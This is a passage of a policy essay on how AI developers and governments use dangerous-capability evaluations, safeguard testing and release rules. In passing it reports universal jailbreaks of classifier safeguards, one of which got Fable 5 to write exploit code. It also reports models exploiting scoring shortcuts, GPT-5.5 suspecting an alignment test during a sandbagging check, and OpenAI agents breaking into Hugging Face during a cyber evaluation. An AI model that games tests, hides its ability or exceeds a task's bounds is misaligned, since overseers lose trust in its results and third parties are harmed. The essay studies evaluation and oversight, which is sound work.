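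Anthropic informs its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of the board's members, after the decision is made. It needs their approval only when the decision relies heavily on marginal risk, the argument that its models add little to the danger other developers' models already pose. Otherwise, two people can overrule the testers without anyone else's agreement. The board can replace the chief executive, but that is a slow way to stop a launch. Employees provide a weaker check, since at least 200 of them receive the unredacted report and any of them can anonymously report a suspected breach of the policy.

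OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and again before public release, with oversight by an internal Safety Advisory Group and a board committee.

### Finding out whether the protection works

Anthropic documented its safeguard testing in unusual detail in May 2025, when it first used a stricter set of protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) begins with the attack the protections have to stop. Biosecurity specialists had told Anthropic that a model would mostly help a weapon-maker through repeated exchanges over a long period. A single publicly available fact, such as the chemical formula of sarin, adds little. Anthropic therefore concentrated on universal jailbreaks, which reliably get a model to ignore its protections across many requests.

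Its main defence was a set of classifiers, separate language models that monitor what users ask and what the model answers, and block a narrow range of dangerous material. Anthropic's own red-teamers then tried to get past the classifiers, as did outside researchers in a bug bounty, a scheme that pays people who report weaknesses. The first round took place before the launch, with the new classifiers guarding an older model. The attackers found a small number of jailbreaks that might have worked in practice.

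When someone reports a jailbreak, Anthropic ranks it by severity and aims to strengthen the classifiers within days to weeks. One method is to have a language model generate many variations on the reported attack and to train a classifier on them. Anthropic's research found that this works well against similar attacks but less well against different ones, so a retest that only repeats the reported attack will make the repair look better than it is. The retest also has to include legitimate requests, because a classifier that blocks every question about viruses would stop the attack but also block virologists from using the model for their work.

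Testing continues after release. Slower monitoring systems search past traffic for harmful exchanges that the classifiers missed, and specialist firms watch public forums and black markets for jailbreaks.

The engineers who maintain the classifiers need these results most, and they can presumably fix most weaknesses without asking the chief executive. A weakness goes to executives when it can't be fixed, or when the fix would delay a launch or block too many legitimate users. The people who decide on release can then accept the weakness and go ahead with the release.

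Finding a jailbreak before release is useful however likely an attack seems, because it usually takes little effort to fix. Finding no jailbreak is much weaker evidence about the safeguards than finding one. The Frontier Model Forum warns that the most dangerous attacks may be discovered only after release, when many different people try to find them.

The result also depends on how skilled the attackers in the test are. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes an evaluation of GPT-5.5 by the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body. The institute's experts found a universal jailbreak that worked across the malicious cyber requests OpenAI had given them. If they had tried only simple prompts, OpenAI could have claimed at most that the safeguards resisted amateurs. The playbook also warns that testers who spend far more than any plausible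 attacker may overstate how likely or severe a problem is.

### Whether tests bring out the full ability

For a capability test to reduce risk through a release decision, four premises have to hold:

1. The test brings out the model's full ability.
2. The threshold matches a real danger.
3. The company acts when a model crosses the threshold.
4. The action works.

Company reports from 2025 gave good reasons to doubt that tests brought out everything a model could do. Anthropic ran two of its models on part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.24, and an earlier version, Sonnet 3.6, scored 0.21. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had already recorded a score of 0.51 for Sonnet 3.6 on the same tasks. That was 0.30 higher than Anthropic's score for the same model, ten times the difference Anthropic found between its two models. Anthropic noted that its scores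 and METR's were not directly comparable, but it did not explain why its own were so much lower.

Google DeepMind had a similar problem with its only test of AI research ability. It first reported a score of about 0.15, based on one attempt. The score rose to about 0.72 when DeepMind recalculated it to allow several attempts. People using a model for real work can often try several times and keep the best answer, so the higher score probably better reflects what the model can do in practice. These tests measured AI research ability, but allowing only one attempt would also understate a model's ability to write exploits.

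Developers have since accepted much of this criticism. OpenAI now calls avoidable under-elicitation a measurement failure and says testers should report a score as a lower bound if it is still rising when they stop. In one UK AI Security Institute exercise, models did up to 59% better when testers raised the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes), and performance was still improving at the larger budget. OpenAI also recommends reporting the expected cost of each success, since some attackers can afford many attempts.

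A score can also be too high. METR estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that it can complete with a given reliability. Its first estimate for GPT-5.4 was about 13 hours, but this fell to about 6 hours when human reviewers discounted successes that came from exploiting shortcuts in the tasks or scoring.

Deliberate underperformance is harder to judge. Apollo Research told GPT-5.5, in effect, that high scores might block its deployment, and the model still answered correctly. But in 52% of those samples, its reasoning showed clear signs that it suspected an alignment test, compared with none in the control condition. OpenAI therefore treats the reassuring result with caution.

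OpenAI wrote these recommendations for outside testers, and publishing them doesn't guarantee that the company's own release tests meet the same standard. Anthropic has moved away from fixed rules for elicitation, the process of bringing out a model's abilities. Its first policy specified how much computing power testers should use for this and set a sixfold safety buffer. Since October 2024, testers have had to match the effort they expect from real attackers. According to the changelog in the current policy, the science of evaluation was not mature enough to say how large a buffer should be. That is probably right, but an outsider could check a sixfold buffer more easily than a judgement about attackers.

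### Whether thresholds match a real danger

In 2025 the companies mostly didn't explain how they got from a test score to a judgement about danger. OpenAI reported that o3 had matched or substantially outperformed human experts on three of four biology tests. It concluded that its models were only "on the cusp" of helping novices create known biological threats, without saying what result would have shown that they could already do so. Google DeepMind judged that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked dangerous biological and chemical abilities, and reported results from six multiple-choice tests with no human scores for comparison.

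Anthropic gave thresholds for many tests but seldom explained what the thresholds meant or which tests counted most. Its report on Claude 3.7 Sonnet said that scores on one biology benchmark had become too high for the benchmark to rule out danger. Its next report used the benchmark again without mentioning this limitation. The companies may have reached the right conclusion in all these cases, but readers could not tell which results would have changed it.

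Part of this vagueness was deliberate. In October 2024 Anthropic stopped specifying its decisive tests in advance and instead required its staff to argue that a model was sufficiently far below the threshold. It reasoned that fixed tests could miss new risks or be stricter than the danger warranted, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand. This flexibility makes sense for measurement, but it also lets a company decide which scores matter after seeing them.

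Reporting has improved since then in one respect. Anthropic's Risk Reports have to connect a model's capabilities to specific threat models and safeguards, and explain why the company thinks the benefits justify the remaining risk. But still no published result would settle whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic says it can't yet give highly specific detail in advance about which evaluations will decide this. It has also kept revising the thresholds, changing the one for new chemical and biological weapons in May 2026, and the one for automated AI research in April and again in July.

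Anthropic (2026) described a "zone of ambiguity" for biological risk when it announced its rewritten policy. It explained that its models pass most of the tests that are quick and easy to run, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but that passing them doesn't show the risk is high either. Anthropic supported an extensive trial in a real laboratory to get better evidence. The results were still ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

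OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity is closer to the harm itself, since a model that can break into many well-defended systems unaided is plainly dangerous. Anthropic's current policy has no cyber threshold, although cyber ability is a core test for both OpenAI and Google (thezvi, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*). Williams and Freund add in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a GovAI analysis, that the old policy never had a formal cyber threshold either and only listed the subject as under assessment. Anthropic can still test for cyber ability and restrict a model because of it, but its framework doesn't specify a level at which it must.

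### Acting on "we cannot rule it out"

A developer can add safeguards without settling whether a model is dangerous. Anthropic first used its ASL-3 protections in May 2025, when it launched Claude Opus 4 before determining whether the model needed them. Its rules required stronger protection if a model had reached the threshold, or if the company had not yet determined that the model was sufficiently far below it. Opus 4 had done clearly better than its predecessor on some proxy tests for weapons work, and some outside red-teamers said it behaved differently in kind from any model they had tested.

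The second half of that rule changes what happens when the evidence is unclear. If a company adds protection only after a positive finding, it can launch a model unprotected after an inconclusive test. Under this rule, it must add protection unless testers produce a convincing negative result that rules the danger out. The company can still wrongly rule out the danger if weak elicitation makes a dangerous model look safe.

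Whether the rule is reasonable depends on how burdensome the protection is. A small chance of danger justifies protection that imposes little burden, as in the earlier worked example, so "we cannot rule it out" is often reason enough to add it. If the only adequate protection is a long pause, the company would need much stronger evidence. ASL-3 was a fairly light burden because the classifiers added only moderate computing costs and blocked only some legitimate requests, and Anthropic could remove them if further tests showed that the model didn't need them.

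It is less clear that the tests of Opus 4 caused the decision. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was below the threshold but had improved on some weapons-related tasks, and after launching it, Anthropic had already decided to use stronger protections on its next, most advanced model. The tests of 3.7 Sonnet gave the company several months to prepare. The later tests still affected what it did, since it released Claude Sonnet 4 alongside Opus 4 under the older protections after Sonnet 4 showed more modest gains.

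OpenAI used similar reasoning in July 2025 for ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and carry out tasks for its user. OpenAI treated the system as having High capability in biology and switched on the corresponding safeguards, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

The most disruptive case for a developer so far is GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in the model, which was still in development. It had reached that conclusion the night before, based on several days of internal tests and expert judgement. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI expanded its testing, paused internal work that didn't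 meet stricter security requirements, and said it would slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place, as its framework required.

By 1 September OpenAI had classed Astra as Critical, a level it had previously considered only possible for the model. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI would still release the model soon, but would give only a small group of testers its most advanced cyber functions. OpenAI planned to extend access later through Daybreak Blue, a programme for defensive work.

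OpenAI had another reason for caution that summer besides the test results. In July, its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cyber evaluation. OpenAI immediately paused much of the work in which its models could run code or reach the internet, and it says that raising the security of its research systems brought "great cost and delays". The limits on Astra also partly suited its business. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI sees sales of defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue, so it had a reason to offer these functions to selected partners anyway. Slowing the development of its flagship is harder to explain commercially.

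In these cases the companies acted on results they considered uncertain, which is good evidence that they respond when a model comes near a threshold. But they responded by adding protection to the model and then releasing it, so the cases don't show what a company would do if a model crossed a threshold and adequate protection didn't exist.

### Anthropic's 2026 rewrite

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards would keep the risk acceptable. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge.

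Anthropic published its own theory of change for the old policy and assessed how it had gone. The company had hoped that thresholds would force it to build safeguards and would encourage other developers to adopt similar rules. It says both happened. It developed the classifiers to comply with ASL-3, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published broadly similar frameworks within months. It had also hoped that when a model crossed a threshold, the evidence would persuade other companies and governments to act. This mostly failed because Anthropic was itself unsure whether its models had crossed the thresholds, so its case to outsiders was weak.

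The other reason was that the next safeguards seemed impossible for one company to implement alone. According to a RAND report that Anthropic cites, protecting model weights against the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic had expected governments to be coordinating such measures by the time it needed them, but they had moved slowly. It argues that if it paused alone, developers with weaker protections would set the pace, and it would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor quotes an executive as saying that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

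Anthropic still promises to maintain protections at least as strong as ASL-3. Under the current version, it will also delay development or release if it has a clear lead over its competitors, or if all the relevant competitors have strong safety measures that it has not yet matched. The promise to delay applies only to models that Anthropic calls highly capable, meaning those that cross its threshold for automated AI research. A model that could replace the specialists behind a new biological weapon would not trigger this promise unless it also crossed that threshold. In other cases, Anthropic says only that it would strongly consider pausing.

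For such a model, Anthropic plans to apply ASL-3-strength protections to a wider range of uses and to send policymakers recommendations for detecting and responding to the threat. It recommends a stricter standard for the industry, under which developers would argue convincingly that even well-resourced attackers won't become significantly more dangerous by jailbreaking or stealing the model.

thezvi, a blogger who reviewed the new policy in detail, considers the lack of a gate before release its most important fault. The company promises to make a strong argument for safety and then judges whether its own argument is strong, and a company that badly wants to release a model can always find an argument that convinces it. thezvi also worries that Anthropic will no longer maintain the practical ability to pause, and says the rewrite broke promises that many people had relied on when making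 important decisions.

Williams and Freund were also critical at first. They argued that a pause would have been a believable signal of serious danger because it would have required a sacrifice, whereas a report that admits high risk and then justifies the release won't get the same reaction. They fear that some of the 11 other companies with similar frameworks will weaken theirs without offering anything in return. Anthropic could easily have promised more, they suggest, such as a board vote before it releases models above a certain level.

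They came to view the change more favourably, partly because the old pledge was weaker than it looked. Since its second version, the policy had included a footnote that let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same threshold without equivalent safeguards. They already doubted that the company would ever pause, and they think honesty about this is better than a promise it won't keep. They also value the Risk Reports, which also cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally.

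The rewrite also changes the incentives of the people who run and interpret the tests. Williams and Freund report Anthropic's argument that the old policy discouraged it from declaring that a model had crossed a high threshold, because that would have triggered very costly measures or a pause. Without those consequences, a company has less reason to elicit a model's capabilities weakly or interpret results generously. The change may therefore make testing more honest, but also make it less certain that anyone will act on the results. It is worthwhile only if someone else acts on the reports, and by Anthropic's own account the earlier evidence had not persuaded governments to do much.

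In August, OpenAI slowed Astra while its rivals carried on, which is some evidence that competition does not make slowing down impossible. However, the slowdown lasted only weeks and came soon after OpenAI's own agents had attacked another company. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* on 18 August that the company was also revising its Preparedness Framework, and that its new monitoring added about 20% in computing overhead.

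### Whether the protection lowers the risk

A company's safeguards cover only the threats it chose to address. Anthropic's first ASL-3 classifiers dealt only with biological weapons. Its measures against theft of the model's weights were meant to withstand sophisticated criminals and other non-state groups, and in the month of the launch the company revised its policy to exclude sophisticated insiders. Anthropic explained in the changelog that the main danger at this level was many users getting an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak than through theft. The safeguards match that threat reasonably well, but they leave the model open to theft by a state.

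As one protection against theft, Anthropic began limiting how fast data can leave the systems that hold its model weights. Because the weights are very large files, a thief who has already broken in would need a long time to copy them, and unusual traffic could reveal the theft. The company called these controls preliminary and expected to tighten them until stealing a model unnoticed became very difficult.

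Restricting access, as OpenAI did with Astra's cyber functions, depends on choosing trustworthy users and protecting their accounts rather than on a filter recognising dangerous requests. Restricting access delays defenders outside the chosen group, who can't use the model to find and repair flaws in their own software.

Safeguard tests can measure how much effort it takes to get past a protection, but not how many attacks it prevented. Someone blocked by one company's classifier may use another company's model, or may have lacked the skill to succeed with any model. If a rival offers the same help without a filter, a safeguard that passes every test may hardly change the total risk. Anthropic makes much the same point in defence of its rewrite, but it is also a reason for every developer to protect its models at the same threshold.

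### What outside testers add

Outside testers can help most with the quality of the evidence. According to the Frontier Model Forum, they can check a developer's work by repeating tests or reviewing whether the method and reasoning support the conclusion. They can also test the same claim with their own methods, or supply expertise the company lacks. For example, a biosecurity specialist might design a test that AI researchers wouldn't have thought of.

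Repeating a test is most useful when the result is surprising or close to a threshold. If a developer reports that its model scored just below a dangerous level, a second team may find a scoring error or get a different result with slightly different prompts. METR's score on RE-Bench shows how much a second team can change a result. A reviewer who only reads the documents can't find a scoring error, but can notice that a hacking test measures puzzle-solving rather than hacking ability, or that the company has treated a lack of evidence for danger as evidence of safety.

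Outside testers' findings depend on what the developer gives them, including whether they get a version with limited safety training as well as the public one. Since GPT-5, OpenAI has let METR and Apollo Research read its models' reasoning when they needed it. OpenAI also asks outside testers to state whether their result estimates a model's best ability, compares models or tests a safeguard, because the right set-up depends on the purpose. A fixed set-up allows a fair comparison between models but may not show what one of them can do with better tools.

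Both documents come from developers and reflect their position. The Frontier Model Forum says that outside assessments complement but do not replace internal ones, and it leaves companies to choose when to involve testers and how deeply. It also gives practical reasons for limiting access, including trade secrets, security and a shortage of qualified organisations. These difficulties are real, but a company could easily use them as an excuse to keep out a tester it does not want.

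An outside tester can improve the evidence for a release decision without gaining power over the decision. Anthropic's plans for external review of its Risk Reports have the same limit. The reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic and must not depend entirely on AI companies for their income. They see a nearly unredacted report and can publish their disagreements. But Anthropic requires a review only when a report covers a highly capable model and has significant redactions, or when the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one. The reviewers get 30 days to comment, and Anthropic can release a model without waiting for them.

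## Governments as the user: making policy and setting release conditions

A government can impose rules on every developer at once, and it can order people outside the AI industry, such as grid operators, to prepare for an attack. It can use a dual-use evaluation as evidence for a new rule, as when a senator cites a test to argue for a law. It can also use an evaluation to apply an existing rule, as when an agency tests a model to decide whether a release condition covers it.

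Making policy and setting release conditions call for different tests. A vivid demonstration may persuade a legislature to act even if nobody could repeat it exactly. An agency that applies a rule needs a test that produces consistent results, because a company whose product is at stake will challenge the result.

### Evidence for a new rule

An evaluation result can lead to a new rule only if officials see it, interpret it as the evaluators intended, and have a policy they could adopt in response.

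The results of a recent American test went directly to a policymaker, Senator Maggie Hassan, who had requested an audit from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal matters for Congress. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) describes how investigators covertly tested Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT. They randomly assigned two of the chatbots to a scenario involving an explosive device and two to an attack on the electrical grid. All four refused some requests, removed information or suspended accounts, but the investigators still got usable information from each in less than 12 hours of testing. GAO judged the resulting plans largely viable.

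When the report came out on 18 November 2026, Hassan said Congress must pass legislation quickly. She will chair the Senate's homeland security committee in the new Congress and has promised that one of the committee's first hearings will examine AI risks.

GAO agreed with Anthropic that the trials were too few for statistical significance and couldn't support comparisons between the chatbots. OpenAI asked where the details in the plans had come from, which is a fair question because the investigators had also used outside sources and their own experience. The test shows that people can get past the safeguards, since one success is enough to establish that, but not how much the chatbots added. A legislator would want to know this before deciding how heavy a burden to put on the chatbots' makers.

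The finding supports a rule about the strength of safeguards, but it doesn't point to a particular law. A law about reporting accidents would do little about the weakness GAO found.

In Britain, officials see results early because the government runs the tests. On 1 December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had solved Zero Energy, its hardest simulated cyberattack. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test* (2026), the test took five months to build, and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in just over five hours. The simulated network had no human defenders, and the models ran without their usual safeguards, but the institute called the findings "a floor, not a ceiling".

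The day before, Prime Minister Andy Burnham had said that AI had reached a "tipping point" and that he hoped for a global agreement on it. The institute's tests may well have shaped his view. If they did, that would be conceptual use in Weiss's sense. But a hope for an agreement doesn't specify what officials should do when the next model solves the next test.

### Whether results can persuade

Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, thinks evaluators have expected far too much of their findings. She says that "there is no scientific result that will do the advocacy work for us", though people once believed results would shock lawmakers into action, or give AI safety credibility without the work of building public agreement. Because most people know too little about advanced AI and the law has too little precedent for its risks, she argues, somebody has to attach a recommendation,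 a policy and a means of enforcement to a finding.

An evaluator who finds that a model can move through a simulated network has to explain what the finding means, why it matters and what to do about it, usually to someone with little time. A food inspector who finds salmonella in a factory doesn't have to argue that it is dangerous, because the law already determines what happens next.

Jim Babcock replies that experts need the results too. This matters for policy because the people who draft a bill and decide which danger it should cover first will ask experts. But he largely concedes Elmore's point about lawmakers. He also doesn't say who the experts are, and many of them work for AI developers, who can use a hard new benchmark to make their models more capable.

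The GAO audit fits Elmore's account well, since the demand for legislation came from Hassan herself. So does the fate of HB 286, a Utah bill that would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. The bill cleared a House committee without dissent. It died in the state Senate after the White House wrote that it was "categorically opposed", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). A benchmark score probably would not have changed the outcome.

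### One trial, two readings

Even an attentive official may not read a result as the evaluators intended. Leicht calls this the "rabbit-duck problem", after the drawing that people can see as either animal. Evaluators typically report that a model does something dangerous under certain conditions. Readers who already feared the danger take this as confirmation, while those who didn't point to the conditions and say that the model only did what the testers asked.

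Leicht thinks both readings are often too simple. A dangerous ability may be a by-product of general progress, and the real question may be whether anyone can access it in the finished product. But users also ask models to do bad things. As long as both readings are possible, opposing camps won't agree on a threshold for restricting a model.

Even a careful experiment can fail to rule out either reading, as a large trial of laboratory novices shows. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. They randomly gave 77 of them access to leading language models as well as the internet, and the other 76 access to the internet alone. The models ran without safety classifiers.

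Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. They were given goals but no protocols, and had to pick the right materials from an inventory that also listed irrelevant ones. The preregistered main endpoint was completion of the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus used in research.

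Four people with language models completed all three tasks (5.2%), as did five people without them (6.6%). An official who opposes new rules can cite this result alone. The group with AI did slightly worse on the measure that the researchers had chosen beforehand, even though its models had no safeguards. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences, and the people using them found them less helpful as the weeks went by.

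An official who wants new rules can quote the same paper. The group with language models had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks, including growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%). For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, more people reached the step in this group than in the other. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely.

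That estimate came from an analysis the researchers chose after the trial. Its 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have made success anywhere from about a quarter less likely to more than twice as likely. Under the statistical model, the probability of any improvement was 85.5%.

So few people finished that the main comparison could detect only a very large effect. Five people in the internet group succeeded. For the difference to be significant at the usual 5% level, at least 13 of the 77 people with language models would have had to succeed, about 2.6 times the internet group's rate. The lack of a significant difference therefore does not rule out an uplift that many officials would find alarming.

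How to interpret the result depends partly on the threat model. Someone worried about a lone novice with two months to spare can take some comfort, since only about 6% of all participants finished. For someone worried that many people will keep trying for years, the faster progress through the early steps matters more. Hong and colleagues registered their endpoint in advance, but that doesn't commit an official to any action. If a health ministry had said beforehand what it would do about a doubling, and how sure it needed to be, it would have known that it needed a larger trial.

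Computer-based tests give much more alarming results. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that access to language models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, roughly quadrupling the odds of a correct answer. The studies are compatible, because answering a question about a procedure is easier than carrying it out. But an official who hears about only one of them will probably misjudge the danger.

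### Incentives for alarming results

Evaluators and companies also affect which results officials hear about. Leicht argues that journalists and social media reward frightening findings about what a model can do. A finding makes almost as good a headline if the model did the frightening thing in 1% of runs as in 50%, so evaluators get little credit for measuring how often it happens. Leicht also accuses developers of using such findings as publicity. Developers can encourage these findings through the access they give testers and the results they feature in their reports.

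Funding makes the suspicion worse. Many prominent evaluators get money from the same sources as the policy groups that campaign for mandatory evaluations, so opponents can say that the campaigners are trying to create business for their sister organisations. Leicht's example is Dan Hendrycks, who helped to draft SB 1047, a failed California AI bill, while involved with Gray Swan, a for-profit evaluation company. Hendrycks later resolved the conflict of interest, but Leicht thinks the bill had already lost support because of it. Leicht proposes separating the people who run tests from those who argue for making tests compulsory.

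This account of the incentives is plausible, but it doesn't show how often they distort the findings. The novice trial is a counterexample, since its abstract begins the results with the lack of a significant difference. Registering the endpoint made it much harder for the researchers to lead with a more dramatic result. Evaluators could also register their endpoints without waiting for their funding to be reorganised.

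Leicht also worries that people get used to doing nothing about worrying results. If a company publishes such a result but releases the model anyway and no disaster follows, opponents of regulation can cite that release the next time evaluators raise an alarm. Leicht argues that if the results show serious present danger, evaluators should be demanding that companies stop, but if they only show where the technology is heading, dramatic reporting will make people discount a real warning later.

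As a remedy, Leicht proposes attaching a recommendation to each evaluation, from "don't release this at all" to "release this with no limitations", and saying whether the finding concerns the present model or future ones. Officials would then at least know what the evaluators thought should happen. But this would put evaluators in an awkward position, because a release decision involves judgements about benefits that their tests don't measure.

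### The June 2026 executive order

When Leicht wrote, no jurisdiction required a model to pass specific tests before release. The US government has since built a voluntary process for testing models before release. An executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave agencies 60 days to design it.

The order covers only cyber capabilities. It requires the agencies to develop a classified set of benchmarks and a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence service, decides which models qualify after consulting other officials. A developer that takes part can ask whether its model qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted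 partners. Officials help choose those partners.

The order contains a fairly complete theory of change. A high score gives defenders a head start. Trusted partners use the model to find flaws in their own systems, and a clearinghouse led by the Treasury coordinates the search for flaws and the distribution of repairs. Elsewhere, the order says that rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities should get access to such tools. The plan can reduce risk without keeping the model from the public, provided these organisations can repair their systems in time.

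That condition may be hard to meet. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a draft in May allowed the government up to 90 days of access, and some industry officials wanted 14. The signed order sets no minimum period between release to trusted partners and public release. A small hospital that gets a list of flaws a week before the public release may still be vulnerable on release day.

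Officials can't use the order to block a release because, as Tech Policy Press points out, its text forbids mandatory licensing or preclearance. Some in the administration had compared the planned system to an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves medicines.

The White House said on 3 August that it had finalised the testing framework, but *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reported that it had not disclosed the document, the metrics or the date when companies would start using it. An official said that the agencies had met their deadline and were discussing next steps (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). The framework was still secret in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Neither the government nor the companies have to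 publish results or say who took part. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, volunteered that his company had submitted Astra and found the process "productive".

So only a small group of officials see the results, along with the developers when the officials think it appropriate. The officials have good reason to hide the test tasks, but their reason for not telling the public which companies took part is less clear.

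The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the order for letting the NSA director both set the standard and decide whether a model meets it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres with security clearance, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the work. These centres don't depend on developers for money, and they already handle classified material. The paper also recommends that NIST publish the criteria for becoming a trusted partner. Under both changes, the agencies would still make the final decision and the test tasks would stay secret, so secrecy is a weak argument against them.

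The government's best-known testing body has meanwhile become less visible. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). According to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), it has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. Its $10 million budget is about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Two former officials said the government had recently asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office.

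Supporters of that arrangement think it could bring the centre more influence and money. Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute its findings. The arrangement brings the testers closer to people who can act, but if those people ignore a warning, nobody else may know about it.

### What state and European laws require

State laws let more people see results but give officials little power over a release. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. According to *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment (Ziosi et al., 2026), the law has companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and gives public bodies ways to check the companies' claims.

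The law puts its main duties on developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations and earn over $500 million a year. They have to publish a safety framework and, when they release a new model, a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risks, including how far they used third-party evaluators. The state's Office of Emergency Services receives reports of serious incidents and regular summaries of the risks from models that companies use internally. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation.

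A company can break the law by hiding its assessment, lying about it or ignoring its own framework, but an alarmingly high score on a weapons test is not in itself a violation. The public can read the summary, but neither they nor the Office of Emergency Services can use it to delay the release.

In the short run, then, SB 53 mostly produces evidence for later rules, which Ziosi and co-authors see as its main purpose. They argue that governments risk entrenching bad policies if they act too early and leaving people exposed if they wait, and that the law eases this dilemma by making companies generate evidence in the meantime. That works only if someone later turns the evidence into rules, so the law depends on the premises that Elmore and Leicht doubt.

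New York's RAISE Act follows much the same approach and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers will have to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to a new state office within 72 hours, and the attorney general can seek fines. New York officials can't block a release based on a test result either. According to Ziosi, SB 53 has inspired a similar framework in Illinois.

The European Union gives its officials more power. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Developers of such models must evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, and reduce the risks they find. They must also protect the models against theft and report serious incidents to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. Developers that follow the EU's code of practice send the office a report on each model's risks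 and safeguards.

The Commission can demand documents and run its own evaluation of a model. If it finds a serious risk, it can require the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers took effect on 2 August 2026. Developers don't need approval to release a model, so if the Commission disagrees with a company's assessment, it may have to act after millions of people have started using the model.

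### Fable 5: from a reported weakness to a shutdown

The American government acted much faster in June 2026, using a power that had little to do with AI testing. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. Fable 5 uses the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners for defensive security work. Less than three months earlier, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), the company had thought no existing safeguards were enough for such a model.

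Researchers at Amazon found a way to get past Fable 5's safeguards. They prompted it to identify several software flaws, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the government learned of the Amazon report and responded on 12 June with an export control directive that barred foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using either model. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

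Anthropic said at the time that the weakness was narrow and that it had not received detailed written support for the government's position. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called the directive the first known American use of export controls of this kind.

Anthropic later explained why it considered the weakness minor. It sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that a jailbreak has to get through a margin of safety before it reaches anything dangerous. Anthropic thought the Amazon method got only into that margin. It also found that less capable models could identify the same flaws, and that all eight other models it tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code.

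Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, though it also interrupts ordinary programming work more often. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards, and Anthropic says the testers agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. On 26 June the government let Mythos 5 return to roughly 100 companies and federal agencies, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day.

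The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that the Commerce Department lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to a set of security commitments. Anthropic says these include giving officials earlier access to its models and safeguards, telling them quickly about significant jailbreaks, and setting aside staff and computing power for joint research.

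In this case the finding reached people with the power to act on it, and they did so within three days of the launch. Ten days before they acted, an order had ruled out mandatory licensing. That ban applies only to the order's own section on model releases, and another clause preserves the agencies' existing legal powers. An official who wants to act on a test result may therefore be able to use a law written for another purpose.

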